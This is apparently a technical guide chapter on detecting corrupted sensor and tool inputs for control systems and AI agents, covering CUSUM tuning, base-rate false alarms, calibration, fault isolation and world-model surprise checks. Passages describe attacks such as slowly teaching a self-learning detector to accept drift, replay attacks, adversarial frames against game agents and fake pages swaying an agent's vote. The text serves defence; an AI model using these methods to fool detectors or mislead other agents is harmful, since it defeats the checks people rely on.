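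The allowance determines which shifts the CUSUM detects fastest. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the allowance should be half the size of the shift that matters most. This choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all tests with the same average time between false alarms. A smaller allowance suits smaller shifts but makes the CUSUM slower to detect large ones.

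A CUSUM can also start at *h*/2 instead of zero. This is useful just after a repair, when the fault may still be present. In the textbook's figures, the head start cuts the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 checks to 430.

All these delays hold only if the shift stays in the residual. The inlet meter's error does, but the effect of an offset in the tank's level sensor on the observer residual shrinks by a fifth each minute. With an offset of 0.02 metres and no noise, the standardised residuals are 1.8, 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and so on, and the CUSUM climbs to 3.6 and then falls without raising an alarm.

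When the designer knows what pattern a fault will produce in the residuals, the test can weight the residuals to match it. For the offset in the level sensor, the test would multiply successive residuals by 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on before adding them. With an offset of 0.05 metres, the weighted sum after five minutes averages 7 of its own standard deviations above zero, compared with 4.5 for the first residual alone.

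### Tuning a CUSUM to a chosen false-alarm rate

No simple exact formula gives the CUSUM threshold for a desired false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths calculate it numerically for a CUSUM driven by the squared distance from the chi-squared test. For healthy data, these distances are never negative and average *m*, the number of sensors, so the allowance must be larger than *m*. Otherwise *S* keeps climbing and eventually triggers a false alarm, however high the threshold. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, *S* kept growing when the allowance was 5% below this minimum and stayed bounded when it was 5% above.

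Once the designer has chosen an allowance, the method has four steps:

1. Guess a threshold and divide the range from zero to the threshold into small intervals.
2. Use the chi-squared distribution to work out the probability that *S* moves from each interval to each other interval in one check, or passes the threshold.
3. Calculate how many checks it takes on average for *S* to go from zero to an alarm. If *R* is the table of probabilities for moves that stay below the threshold, the answer is the first entry of (*I* − *R*)⁻¹**1**, where *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. One divided by this number is the false-alarm rate per check.
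4. Adjust the threshold and repeat until the rate matches the target.

For a target false alarm rate of 2%, the method gave a threshold of 12.3 with an allowance 5% above the minimum and 4.1 with an allowance of twice the minimum. In simulation, the actual rates were 1.96% and 2.02%. For a target of 25%, they were about 20%. The simulated noise was exactly the kind that the calculation assumes. Even a 2% rate means one false alarm in 50 checks, far more than most operators would want.

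### Correlated residuals

The figures of 370 and 465 apply when each residual is independent of the last. A Kalman filter produces independent residuals only when its model is exactly right. Chin and Apley (2008) point out in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* that no model is exactly right in practice. With an imperfect model, a positive residual tends to follow another positive one.

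A CUSUM is especially vulnerable to positively correlated residuals because it adds them up, and they cancel less than independent ones do. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before and the correlation dies away geometrically, the sum of a long series has three times the variance it would have if the residuals were independent. Its standard deviation is 1.7 times as large, so a threshold of 5 acts more like a threshold of 2.9, and false alarms become more than ten times as frequent.

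Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, studied a three-sigma test on autocorrelated data, with limits based on the standard deviation of the correlated data themselves. False alarms were rarer than the usual one in 370, because large values come in clusters separated by long quiet periods, but the test also took longer to detect a real shift. After Wieringa tightened the limits to restore the usual rate, a correlation of 0.6 made little difference to the delay, while 0.9 made the test considerably slower.

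Another remedy is to model the correlation and test what remains. This restores control of the false-alarm rate, but the new residuals may adapt to the fault just as the tank's observer does. Chin and Apley set several such tests to give one false alarm in 500 checks. With independent data, the fastest test detected a step change of a given size in 5.5 checks on average. When the correlation between successive values was 0.9, detecting a step of the same size took at least 130 checks.

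### Why most alarms may be false

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms are real. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and one in 10,000 returns corrupted data. The check detects 95% of corrupted outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per call. On an average day it raises 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

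(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0094,

or just under 1%. Better detection hardly helps, since even a check that caught every corrupted output would only raise the share to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 10,500 calls.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. If the software detected every affected record and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it detected only 70% of affected records, the share would be 58%. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share would be about 2% even with perfect detection.

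When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, the detectors that used statistics to look for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close to meeting the requirement. He also cited research on plant operators suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. An attacker can exploit this loss of faith. Axelsson repeats old advice for burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

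The calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of corruption, and nobody knows that rate for most agents. If one call in 100 were corrupted, about half the alarms in the example would be real. The amount of work each alarm creates also matters. A hundred false alarms a day would overwhelm a person who had to investigate each one, but might be acceptable if the agent only had to repeat a quick database query. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

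A second check can make the alarms much more credible. Suppose each alarm triggers another check with the same error rates, and the two checks' errors are independent. About one false alarm and 0.90 true alarms a day remain after both checks, so 47% of the remaining alarms are real. Repeating the same query to the same corrupted database would not give this improvement, because the errors would not be independent.

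Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, and in theory it sacrifices little detection. If the residual follows a bell curve, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in 10,500 means raising the threshold from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations. To keep 95% detection, the corruption must then shift the residual by 5.5 standard deviations instead of 4.2. A database value that is wrong by a factor of ten will often exceed either threshold. However, very few real residuals follow a bell curve that far from the mean.

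### Calibrating on healthy data

Real sensors occasionally produce spikes, and tool outputs can have even stranger errors. For example, noise that follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, exceeds three standard deviations once in 72 checks, compared with once in 370 for normal noise.

The designer can set a threshold without assuming a distribution by recording the check's residuals on healthy data and choosing a quantile of their absolute values. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that 99% of them stay below. Conformal methods make this rule precise for small samples. With *n* healthy cases and a target rate *α*, the designer sorts the absolute residuals from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

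With 999 healthy cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth largest score, at position 990 in ascending order. A new healthy case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

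The 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. For any particular set of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Lower false-alarm rates also take more data to calibrate. A target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 healthy cases, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the largest residual among them. A few corrupted cases in the supposedly healthy data could then raise the threshold greatly.

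### Error rates per step and per run

A false-alarm rate of 1% per call can interrupt many tasks, because an agent can make dozens of calls in each one. If each task, or run, takes 50 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. In the earlier example, 10,000 calls a day would make 200 such runs, and the check would interrupt about 79 of them.

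To keep the false-alarm rate to 1% per run, the designer can divide 1% by the number of steps, which gives 0.02% per call for a 50-step run. This is safe even when the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With normally distributed noise, the threshold rises to 3.7 standard deviations. A shift of three standard deviations still takes only about four checks to detect, but a shift of one standard deviation takes about 300, six times the length of the run.

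Calibrating on whole runs is often better. The designer records the largest residual in each healthy run, or the highest value that the CUSUM reaches, and applies the conformal rule to those maxima. With 199 healthy runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5% per run, the threshold is the tenth-largest maximum. Steps within a run can be correlated to any degree, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. The runs should be of similar length, since a longer run has more chances to produce a large residual.

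Missed alarms have the same ambiguity. Axelsson calls it the unit of analysis problem, and asks how much data a detector should see before it counts as having missed an intrusion. If a false database record stays in use for 20 calls, a check that finds it on the twentieth has a detection rate of 5% per call and 100% per run. The agent's safety depends on whether the alarm came before the harmful action.

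### When normal conditions change

Calibration reflects the conditions under which the designer collected the data, and those conditions can change. A new pump may be noisier, or a software update may change how a tool rounds its numbers. If the standard deviation of the noise grows by 20%, a threshold set at three standard deviations is now at 2.5, and false alarms rise from one in 370 checks to one in 81.

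A CUSUM is even more sensitive to small changes in the average, whatever their cause. In the previous section, deposits in the tank shifted the observer residual by 0.008 metres, or 0.7 standard deviations, although every instrument was accurate. By the textbook's figures, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after 10 to 38 checks on average, and would do so again after every reset until someone corrected the floor area in the model.

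Tests that reuse the same normal data can miss this problem. In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson conjectured that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. A fairer test would calibrate on data from one period and count false alarms in a later one that includes software updates, unusual workloads and seasonal changes.

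One remedy is to recalibrate the threshold regularly on recent data. Some methods do this continuously, raising the threshold a little after each alarm and lowering it a little after each check without one, so that the long-run share of checks that raise alarms stays near its target. But true alarms also raise the threshold, so a persistent fault can gradually push it high enough that the check stops raising alarms.

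An attacker can do this on purpose. Axelsson warns that an intruder can teach a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. An attacker could add slightly more error to the tank's readings each week, and each recalibration would count the larger residuals as healthy. To prevent this, the designer can add data to the calibration set only after an independent source, such as a person with a dipstick, has confirmed them, and can limit how far the threshold can move without someone's approval.

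## Finding which input is corrupted

In the last section, an inlet meter that read 4.5% too high pushed the tank's residual to about −0.011 metres. A level sensor that drifts steadily downwards could produce the same residual, so an agent can't tell from this number alone which reading to stop using. As Chen explains, isolating a fault usually takes several residuals, each responding to a different group of faults.

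### Signature tables

The designer writes down which residual should respond to which fault, then builds residuals to match. Engineers call the result a structured residual set. To make a residual insensitive to a fault, the designer treats that fault as one more disturbance to cancel, using the methods described earlier.

Adding a second level sensor, B, alongside the first, A, makes it possible to find which of the tank's inputs is corrupted. Residual 1 is the observer residual that compares A with the flows, residual 2 does the same for B, and residual 3 is A's reading minus B's. The check records a 1 for each residual beyond its threshold and a 0 for each one within it.

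| Corrupted input | Residual 1 (A and flows) | Residual 2 (B and flows) | Residual 3 (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A flow meter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B, by the same amount | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only one input can be corrupted at a time, the first three rows are enough to identify it. The flow meter row covers both meters and a leak, because each of these upsets the same balance. Closing both valves for a few minutes can help tell some of these causes apart. A meter that reads a fixed percentage too high will correctly read zero, while a leak will keep lowering the level. The pattern 1-1-1 shows at least two inputs are wrong but doesn't identify them.

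The last row is the dangerous case. Suppose A and B both begin to read 0.05 metres too high. Each disagrees with the flows, but they agree with each other, so the pattern is 1-1-0, which usually indicates a faulty flow meter. An agent that accepted that diagnosis would discard the correct flows and act on two false levels. Timing can help, because a sudden shared offset fades from the observer residuals, while the effect of a steady meter error builds up and stays. But if A and B drift down together by 2.25 millimetres a minute, residuals 1 and 2 are exactly the same as those the faulty inlet meter would produce.

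Noise can also spoil the pattern. Suppose only A is offset, by 0.05 metres, and each threshold is three standard deviations. Residual 1 starts above its threshold of 0.034 metres but on average falls below it by the third check. Residual 3 still averages 0.05 metres, but it is noisier and exceeds its threshold of 0.042 metres only about 70% of the time. The check might record 1-0-0 at first, which matches no row, and 0-0-1 later, which fits A and B equally well. Holding each alarm for a few minutes before reading the pattern helps, because residual 3 has a 97% chance of exceeding its threshold at least once in three checks.

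The check can also use the sizes of the residuals, which the table discards. If residuals 1 and 2 are plotted as the coordinates of a point, an error in A moves the point along one axis, an error in B moves it along the other, and an error in a flow meter moves it along the diagonal. The check selects the fault whose direction is nearest to the point. A shared shift in A and B also moves the point along the diagonal, so it still looks the same as a flow meter error. Sheikhi and colleagues note that simultaneous faults are generally harder to handle with this method.

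### Banks of observers

In larger systems, engineers often run several observers side by side, each using different sensors. In Clark's 1978 design, each observer uses only one sensor, which works if every sensor alone is enough to estimate the whole state. Chen describes a related ideal, a set of residuals that each respond to only one fault. Such a set could identify several faults at once, but it is hard to build and usually leaves no freedom to make the residuals robust to model errors. It also needs at least as many measured outputs as faults, according to Sheikhi and colleagues. The tank has two level readings and three possible faults, so it can't have such a set.

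The more common arrangement makes each residual respond to every fault except one, as the tank's three residuals do. A system with five sensors would have five observers, each leaving out a different sensor. If sensor 3 is corrupted, the four observers that use it can produce large residuals, while the residual from the fifth stays near zero. The fifth observer also gives the agent an estimate that the corrupted sensor hasn't affected.

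Leaving out a sensor is easy because the observer simply doesn't use its readings. Faults in pumps and valves are harder to leave out, since their effects pass through the system and can reach every sensor. Chen shows that a residual unaffected by faults in a chosen actuator does not always exist.

Some sensors can't be left out either. *Improved sensor fault detection, isolation, and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (Wang, Anand and colleagues, 2017) calls a sensor critical if the remaining ones aren't enough to determine the full state. The level sensor in the original tank is critical because it is the only one. For critical sensors, the paper uses an open-loop prediction, which relies only on the commands and restarts from an ordinary observer at intervals. It runs several groups of predictions with different restart intervals to balance accuracy against the risk of copying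 in a corrupted reading. The method worked in a simulated suspension system. It assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time, and it doesn't suit unstable systems, where prediction errors can grow exponentially.

### Estimating the probability that each sensor is corrupted

A table of ones and zeros gives a borderline alarm the same weight as an overwhelming one. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) instead keep a running probability that each sensor is under attack. They test this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures acceleration and the pole's rate of rotation. Software combines these measurements into estimates of position, speed, angle and rotation rate, and a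 detector can raise a separate alarm for each estimate.

An attack on the encoder affects position and speed, while an attack on the motion sensor affects speed and rotation rate. After each set of alarms, Bayes' theorem updates the three probabilities, allowing for false and missed alarms. The controller stops using sensors that are probably compromised and recalculates its recent estimates without them.

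The researchers ran 50 simulations of each attack. During the longer attacks, the pole fell every time with all five comparison methods, but much less often with the new method. When readings looked suspicious, most of the comparison methods switched to the model's predictions, which became less accurate as the attack continued. The new method could keep using the sensors that still appeared reliable.

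Overlapping attacks on the encoder and motion sensor were hard to tell apart because both affect the speed estimate. After the encoder attack ended, the method that used only alarms kept the estimated probability of an encoder attack high for about another second. A version that actively tested the sensors corrected this sooner. When a sensor's probability of attack was between 0.50 and 0.59, this version pushed the cart with a force chosen to make the predictions with and without that sensor differ as much as possible, while keeping the cart safe under both.

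This works only if the effect of a command depends on the state. The tank behaves the same at every level, so no choice of inflow can show which of A and B has a constant offset.

### How many corrupted inputs a check can tolerate

The simplest case is a set of sensors that all measure the same quantity directly, without noise. With *q* + 1 sensors, up to *q* corruptions are detectable, because at least one sensor is still correct and its reading will differ from any false one. Correcting *q* corruptions takes 2*q* + 1 sensors, so that the correct ones always form a majority. For example, detecting one corruption takes two sensors, and correcting it takes three.

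These numbers are for the worst case, in which the corrupted copies all report the same false value. Copies that fail independently rarely do this. If two of four sensors fail independently, the two good ones will probably be the only pair that agrees. But an attacker who controls two of the four can make them agree as well, which leaves a tie.

Sensors in a real system usually measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend the majority rule to this case. Take two different starting states and let *z* be the difference between them. A decoder can correct *q* corruptions over *T* steps if and only if every nonzero *z* affects more than 2*q* sensors at some point:

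|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵀ⁻¹*z*)| > 2*q*.

Here *A* and *C* are the model's matrices, not the tank's sensors, and the exponent is *T* − 1. "Supp" means the set of sensors where the difference appears, and the bars denote the number of sensors in that set.

To see why the number must exceed 2*q*, suppose two starting states give different readings on only 2*q* sensors. An attacker can make *q* of those sensors match the false state, while the other *q* still match the true one. All other sensors read the same for both states, so no one can tell from the data which *q* readings are false.

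The result assumes that the model is linear, exactly known and free of noise, and that the decoder knows any legitimate inputs. It also assumes that the attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of at most *q* sensors and can make them report anything. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) drops the assumption that the set is fixed and reaches the same maximum number of correctable errors. With noise, small corruptions can be indistinguishable from ordinary error.

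A model can reduce the number of sensors needed. For a robot moving along a straight track at an unknown constant speed, majority voting on position and speed separately would take three position sensors and three speed sensors to correct one corruption. With a model, three position sensors are enough, because a difference in speed shows up in all three by the second reading.

However, extra sensors can be useless. If a robot has two position sensors and ten speed sensors, and one position sensor has a constant offset, there is no way to tell which one is wrong, because starting position affects only the position readings. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of corrupted sensors a system can correct for is always less than half the total, and that almost all linear systems reach the highest whole number below half, which is five for twelve sensors. The robot is an exception, because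 correction is not guaranteed for even one corrupted sensor.

The guarantee for the tank is also zero, even with trusted flow meters. The signature table can still identify sensor A because the check had A's readings from before the offset began. If A was already wrong at the first reading, the pattern is 0-0-1 and either level sensor could be at fault. A third level sensor would make it possible to identify the faulty one.

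Computing the guarantee for a large system is hard in general. The obvious method tries every subset of sensors, and 30 sensors have more than a billion subsets. It is easier to check whether a system can tolerate just one corrupted sensor. The test in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) requires that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any two are removed, and 30 sensors have only 435 pairs to check.

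The best decoder looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains all the readings, but this search is computationally hard. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the discrepancies, which is computationally efficient but may correct fewer corruptions. When all the sensors measure the same quantity directly, this method amounts to taking the median.

Looking for the smallest set also explains the mistaken diagnosis in the tank. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) call a set of corrupted components unidentifiable if a different set of the same size or smaller could produce the same readings. One faulty flow meter can produce the same readings as a matching drift in A and B, so the search picks the flow meter even though A and B drifted.

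### Telling an attack from a fault

Knowing which input is corrupted doesn't reveal why, and the right response may depend on the cause. A technician can replace a failed sensor, but the replacement won't help if an attacker is altering its readings on the network.

*Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2021) studies how to tell a constant sensor offset from a replay attack, in which an attacker records normal readings and later sends them in place of the real ones, so that the false readings look normal. An offset adds the same amount to every reading, whereas a replay adds the difference between the system's past and present behaviour, which changes over time in a way that the model can predict.

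Their method starts after another detector raises an alarm. It runs two estimators, one assuming a replay and the other an offset, and each fits the unknown size of the corruption it assumes. If the mismatch under one assumption exceeds a threshold that covers the expected estimation error, the method rules that assumption out. If it can't rule out either one, it makes no decision.

In simulations with two sensors, the method correctly ruled out an offset when the corruption was a replay, and ruled out a replay when it was an offset. The offsets were large, at 12 and 13 units, and the system had no disturbances. The method also assumes that only one of the two corruptions is present. It classifies errors by their shape, so it would diagnose a constant offset added by an attacker as a fault.

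The location of a disagreement between readings can be more informative than the shape of the readings. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) put one detector at the controller and another at the plant. The controller's detector is an ordinary residual check. The plant's detector compares each incoming command with the one the controller should have computed from the readings the plant sent. A leak doesn't cause a mismatch, because the controller still receives the true readings and responds as usual. An attacker who changes the readings or commands in transit usually does cause one. In their simulations, comparing the two detectors' responses separated faults from attacks.

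The plant's detector needs a formula for the controller's decisions, and a language-model agent has no such formula. Faults and attacks can also happen together. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) warns that they can mask each other, so testing for each separately may give the wrong diagnosis.

Software logs can supply evidence missing from physical readings. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that physical measurements alone don't accurately distinguish faults from cyberattacks in small local power sources. Its partly automated method traces which software variables affect which physical quantities, then examines the logs and measurements together. The paper applies the method to five cases, including false data, ordinary faults and attacks on computer memory.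 For the tank, a record of someone remotely changing the level sensor's calibration would be much stronger evidence of an attack than the size of the offset.

### Shared causes

The limits above are numbers of corrupted inputs, but one cause can corrupt several. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 became blocked during a climb. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, the blocked sensors both gave a false reading of 4.5 degrees when the limit for the aircraft's speed was 4.2. The flight computer's rule was to accept two similar values, so it disregarded the correct reading from the third sensor. It then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't about to happen.

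Three sensors can outvote one corrupted reading, but in this incident two readings were corrupted. The pilots regained control and landed safely. But EASA (2015), the European aviation regulator, warned that in the worst case, pulling the control stick all the way back would not stop the nose from dropping. A later rule on the US Department of Transportation website required replacing certain sensors and doing heating tests on others.

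Assuming that failures are independent can also make a wrong diagnosis look almost certain. Suppose the tank's level sensors A and B and its flow metering each fail on one day in 1,000. If failures are independent, A and B fail on the same day only once in a million days, so the odds that the pattern 1-1-0 comes from a flow metering fault rather than faults in both sensors are at least 1,000 to 1. If a fault in the sensors' common power supply shifts both readings equally once in 2,000 days, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. Andersson and Dán's method assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, so it would need a separate term for a shared cause.

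A third level sensor helps only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as A and B. It could measure pressure at the bottom of the tank, for example, and have its own power supply and network connection. If A and B drift together, the third sensor's reading still matches the measured flows, whereas if a flow meter is wrong, all three level readings conflict with the measured flows.

The same problem arises when an agent checks facts online. Suppose the manufacturer's page gives a valve's pressure rating as 10 bar, but two resellers give 16 bar because one copied the other's typo. A majority vote would choose 16, just as the flight computer chose the two blocked sensors. If each page has a 10% chance of being wrong, two independent pages are both wrong only 1% of the time, and they give the same wrong figure even less often. If one reseller copies the other, both pages are wrong 10%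 of the time and always agree.

Shared mistakes are a sign of copying. Two independent pages will often give the same correct rating, but they are unlikely to contain the same unusual error or odd sentence. The agent can also follow links and citations back to the original source. But an attacker can publish 20 differently worded pages for almost nothing, so collecting more pages doesn't guarantee that most of them are genuine.

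A safer method is to group inputs by what could corrupt them and count each group once. A stock database and a dashboard that reads from it count as one source, while a supplier's delivery record may be another. If two language models summarise the same false page, their agreement is not further evidence that the page is true.

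## Using a learned world model as the reference

The tank's model is a one-line equation because liquid doesn't appear or vanish. If the agent watched the tank through a camera, even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels would contain 49,152 numbers, and nobody could write an equation for how each should change. A neural network can learn to predict the next image from recordings of earlier images and the agent's actions. The check then works as before, and the residual is the difference between the predicted and actual images. Researchers have built such checks for robots, simulated driving and video games.

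### Prediction and surprise in DreamerV3

Many of these checks use DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a task by trial and error. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested it on more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Minecraft. It trains a world model on its own experience and then practises inside the model's predictions. Four parts of the model matter for a plausibility check:

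- The sequence model keeps a memory, *h*, which it updates at each step from the previous memory, internal state and action.
- The dynamics predictor uses *h* to predict the current internal state, *s*, before the new observation arrives.
- The encoder estimates *s* from *h* and the new observation, *x*, together.
- The decoder turns *h* and *s* back into an observation, such as an image.

This is an observer's predict-and-correct cycle, except that training sets all the weights and nobody chooses what the numbers in *s* represent.

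The gap can be measured in two ways. Prediction error compares the decoder's predicted observation with the actual one. Bayesian surprise compares the model's two estimates of the internal state, with and without the new observation:

surprise = KL[*q*(*s* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *h*)] = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Here *p* is the prediction from memory alone, *q* is the estimate that also uses the observation, and the sum is over all possible states.

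Suppose the internal state has only three values: one third full, two thirds full and full. From memory, the model gives them probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. If the new image changes these to 2%, 96% and 2%, the surprise is 0.03. If it instead changes them to 2%, 2% and 96%, the surprise is 2.7.

The same formula works for the Kalman filter in the original tank. With a gain of 0.2, the surprise is 0.1 times the square of the standardised residual, plus about 0.01, so a threshold on surprise would be equivalent to a chi-squared test. A learned model's surprise has no such known distribution, so the designer has to measure what values are normal on healthy data. Those values need not be close to zero, because DreamerV3's training stops reducing the divergence once it is below 1.

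Like the tank's observer, a learned model can incorporate a lasting corruption into its predictions, because each new observation affects the memory it uses to make the next one.

### Early checks on video-game frames

The idea is older than DreamerV3. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used it to defend game-playing agents against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice but chosen to make a neural network act wrongly. The check predicted the current frame from earlier frames and actions, ran the agent on both the predicted and the actual frame, and compared the resulting action probabilities. If the agent gave 90% to left and 10% to right on the predicted frame, but 20% and 80% on the actual frame, the absolute differences would add up to 1.4 out of a possible 2. Comparing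 actions suits this kind of attack because a tiny change to the pixels causes a large change in the action.

In five Atari games, the check compared well with three single-frame detectors. When the check raised an alarm, the agent acted on the predicted frame, and the agent kept scoring well even when a large share of frames were under attack. Detection depended heavily on the frame predictor's accuracy.

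The attacker in these tests knew the agent's network but didn't know that the check existed. Lin and colleagues argued that an attacker who did know would also have to make the frame predictor produce misleading frames, and they knew of no predictor that could do so. Later attacks on world models have greatly weakened that argument.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) used two networks to protect simulated robots. The first learned to reproduce normal sequences of observations and raised an alarm when any value in its copy was too far from the original. The second replaced the suspect observation with an estimate of the true one. It was trained on recorded data with attacks added, so the robots did not have to run under attack during training. The robots did about as well under attack as robots trained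 to withstand attacks, and the defense did not reduce their performance in normal conditions.

### Prediction error in robots

An agent trained with DreamerV3 normally discards its world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. At each step, the model predicted the next 16 observations without seeing any of them. Once those steps had passed, the check calculated the average error:

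error(*t*) = (1/16) × Σ |predicted *x*(*t*+*i*) − actual *x*(*t*+*i*)|, for *i* = 1 to 16.

This resembles the tank's open-loop residual with frequent restarts, except that the model also has to predict the agent's actions over those steps. The error can therefore grow just because the agent acted differently than the model predicted.

In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps before the researchers raised gravity by 50%. It dropped to its knees and kept trying to get up, and the error increased with each fall.

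In another experiment, a robot arm held a ball at a target position. The researchers tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so that the joint turned further for the same command. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had already peaked at about 1.5 at the start of the run, when the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the elbow fault would also have raised a false alarm during the pick-up. The fault showed much more clearly in the elbow's rotation speed, which had the largest mismatch of any variable.

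The third test used a real 600-gram quadcopter flying around the corners of a one-metre square. When the researchers hit it with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly and then returned to its earlier level. That level was higher than in simulation because the simulator only approximated the real aircraft. The predicted vertical speed was wrong throughout the flight, probably because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

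Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, although they often showed up in individual variables. Averaging hides faults that affect only a few variables. The quadcopter's error covered twelve variables, so an error of 1.2 in one of them would raise the average by only 0.1. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring variables separately or in small groups, but this gives the check more chances to raise a false alarm.

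In all three tests the sensors were accurate, but the gravity, the elbow or the aircraft's motion had changed. The tests therefore show that the check can detect unexpected events, but they don't directly show that it can detect false readings. The closest evidence on false readings came from moving the quadcopter's controller out of simulation, when prediction errors quickly exposed mistakes such as flipped coordinate axes.

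### Choosing sensors by surprise

In 2026, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, applied surprise directly to corrupted sensors. At each step, their agent looks for the subset of sensors that gives the least surprise and acts on the internal state inferred from that subset. Trying every subset would take too long, so the agent uses a shortcut:

1. Calculate the surprise from each sensor alone, with the others blanked out.
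2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the sensors, blank out the most surprising one, then the next as well, and so on, calculating the surprise each time.
4. Use the internal state that gave the least surprise in any of these calculations.

With seven sensors, the shortcut takes at most 14 calculations, while a full search would cover 127 possible subsets. The longer version of the paper, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), reports that the shortcut usually did about as well as the full search. Random sensors were also blanked out during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

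They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five failed sensors. The failures were random noise, glare, jitter (random shifts in brightness or contrast) and delayed frames. As more sensors failed, the score of an ordinary DreamerV3 agent often fell to around zero or below, while the new method's score fell only slightly. Delayed frames reduced every agent's score.

At least one sensor always stayed clean in these experiments, and the corruption was noise, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who chooses false data to mislead it, or fog that affects every camera at once. Several of the seven inputs were overhead maps drawn by the simulator, and one clean map may contain most of what the agent needs to drive.

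The selection rule can also fail, because the least surprising sensor isn't necessarily the most accurate. A sensor that supplies no information leaves the prediction unchanged, so its surprise is zero. If a child runs into the road and only the front camera shows it, that camera will be the most surprising sensor, and the rule could discard it. The method accepts a list of sensors that the agent must always use. Listing the camera would help here, but the agent would then have to use it even when it fails. The rule would also favour an attacker's false data if that data matched the model's prediction.

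### Relying on the prediction with a single sensor

For an agent that has no second sensor to switch to, Zollicoffer and colleagues have the world model reconstruct each frame with its memory emptied and measure the reconstruction error. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent tries to clean up the frame and tests it again. If the frame still fails, the agent ignores it and acts on the model's predicted state. When a later frame passes, the agent realigns its memory with that frame, because the predictions will have drifted from reality.

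DreamerV3 can predict 45 frames from five images and the planned actions, so it can handle short gaps. But no model can predict from memory alone that a car will pull out during the gap. In a four-lane driving task, the method scored higher than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent and two other methods under every type of noise tested. Corrupting a larger share of frames generally did more damage than making the corruption stronger, as you would expect if the agent depends on occasional clean frames to correct its drift.

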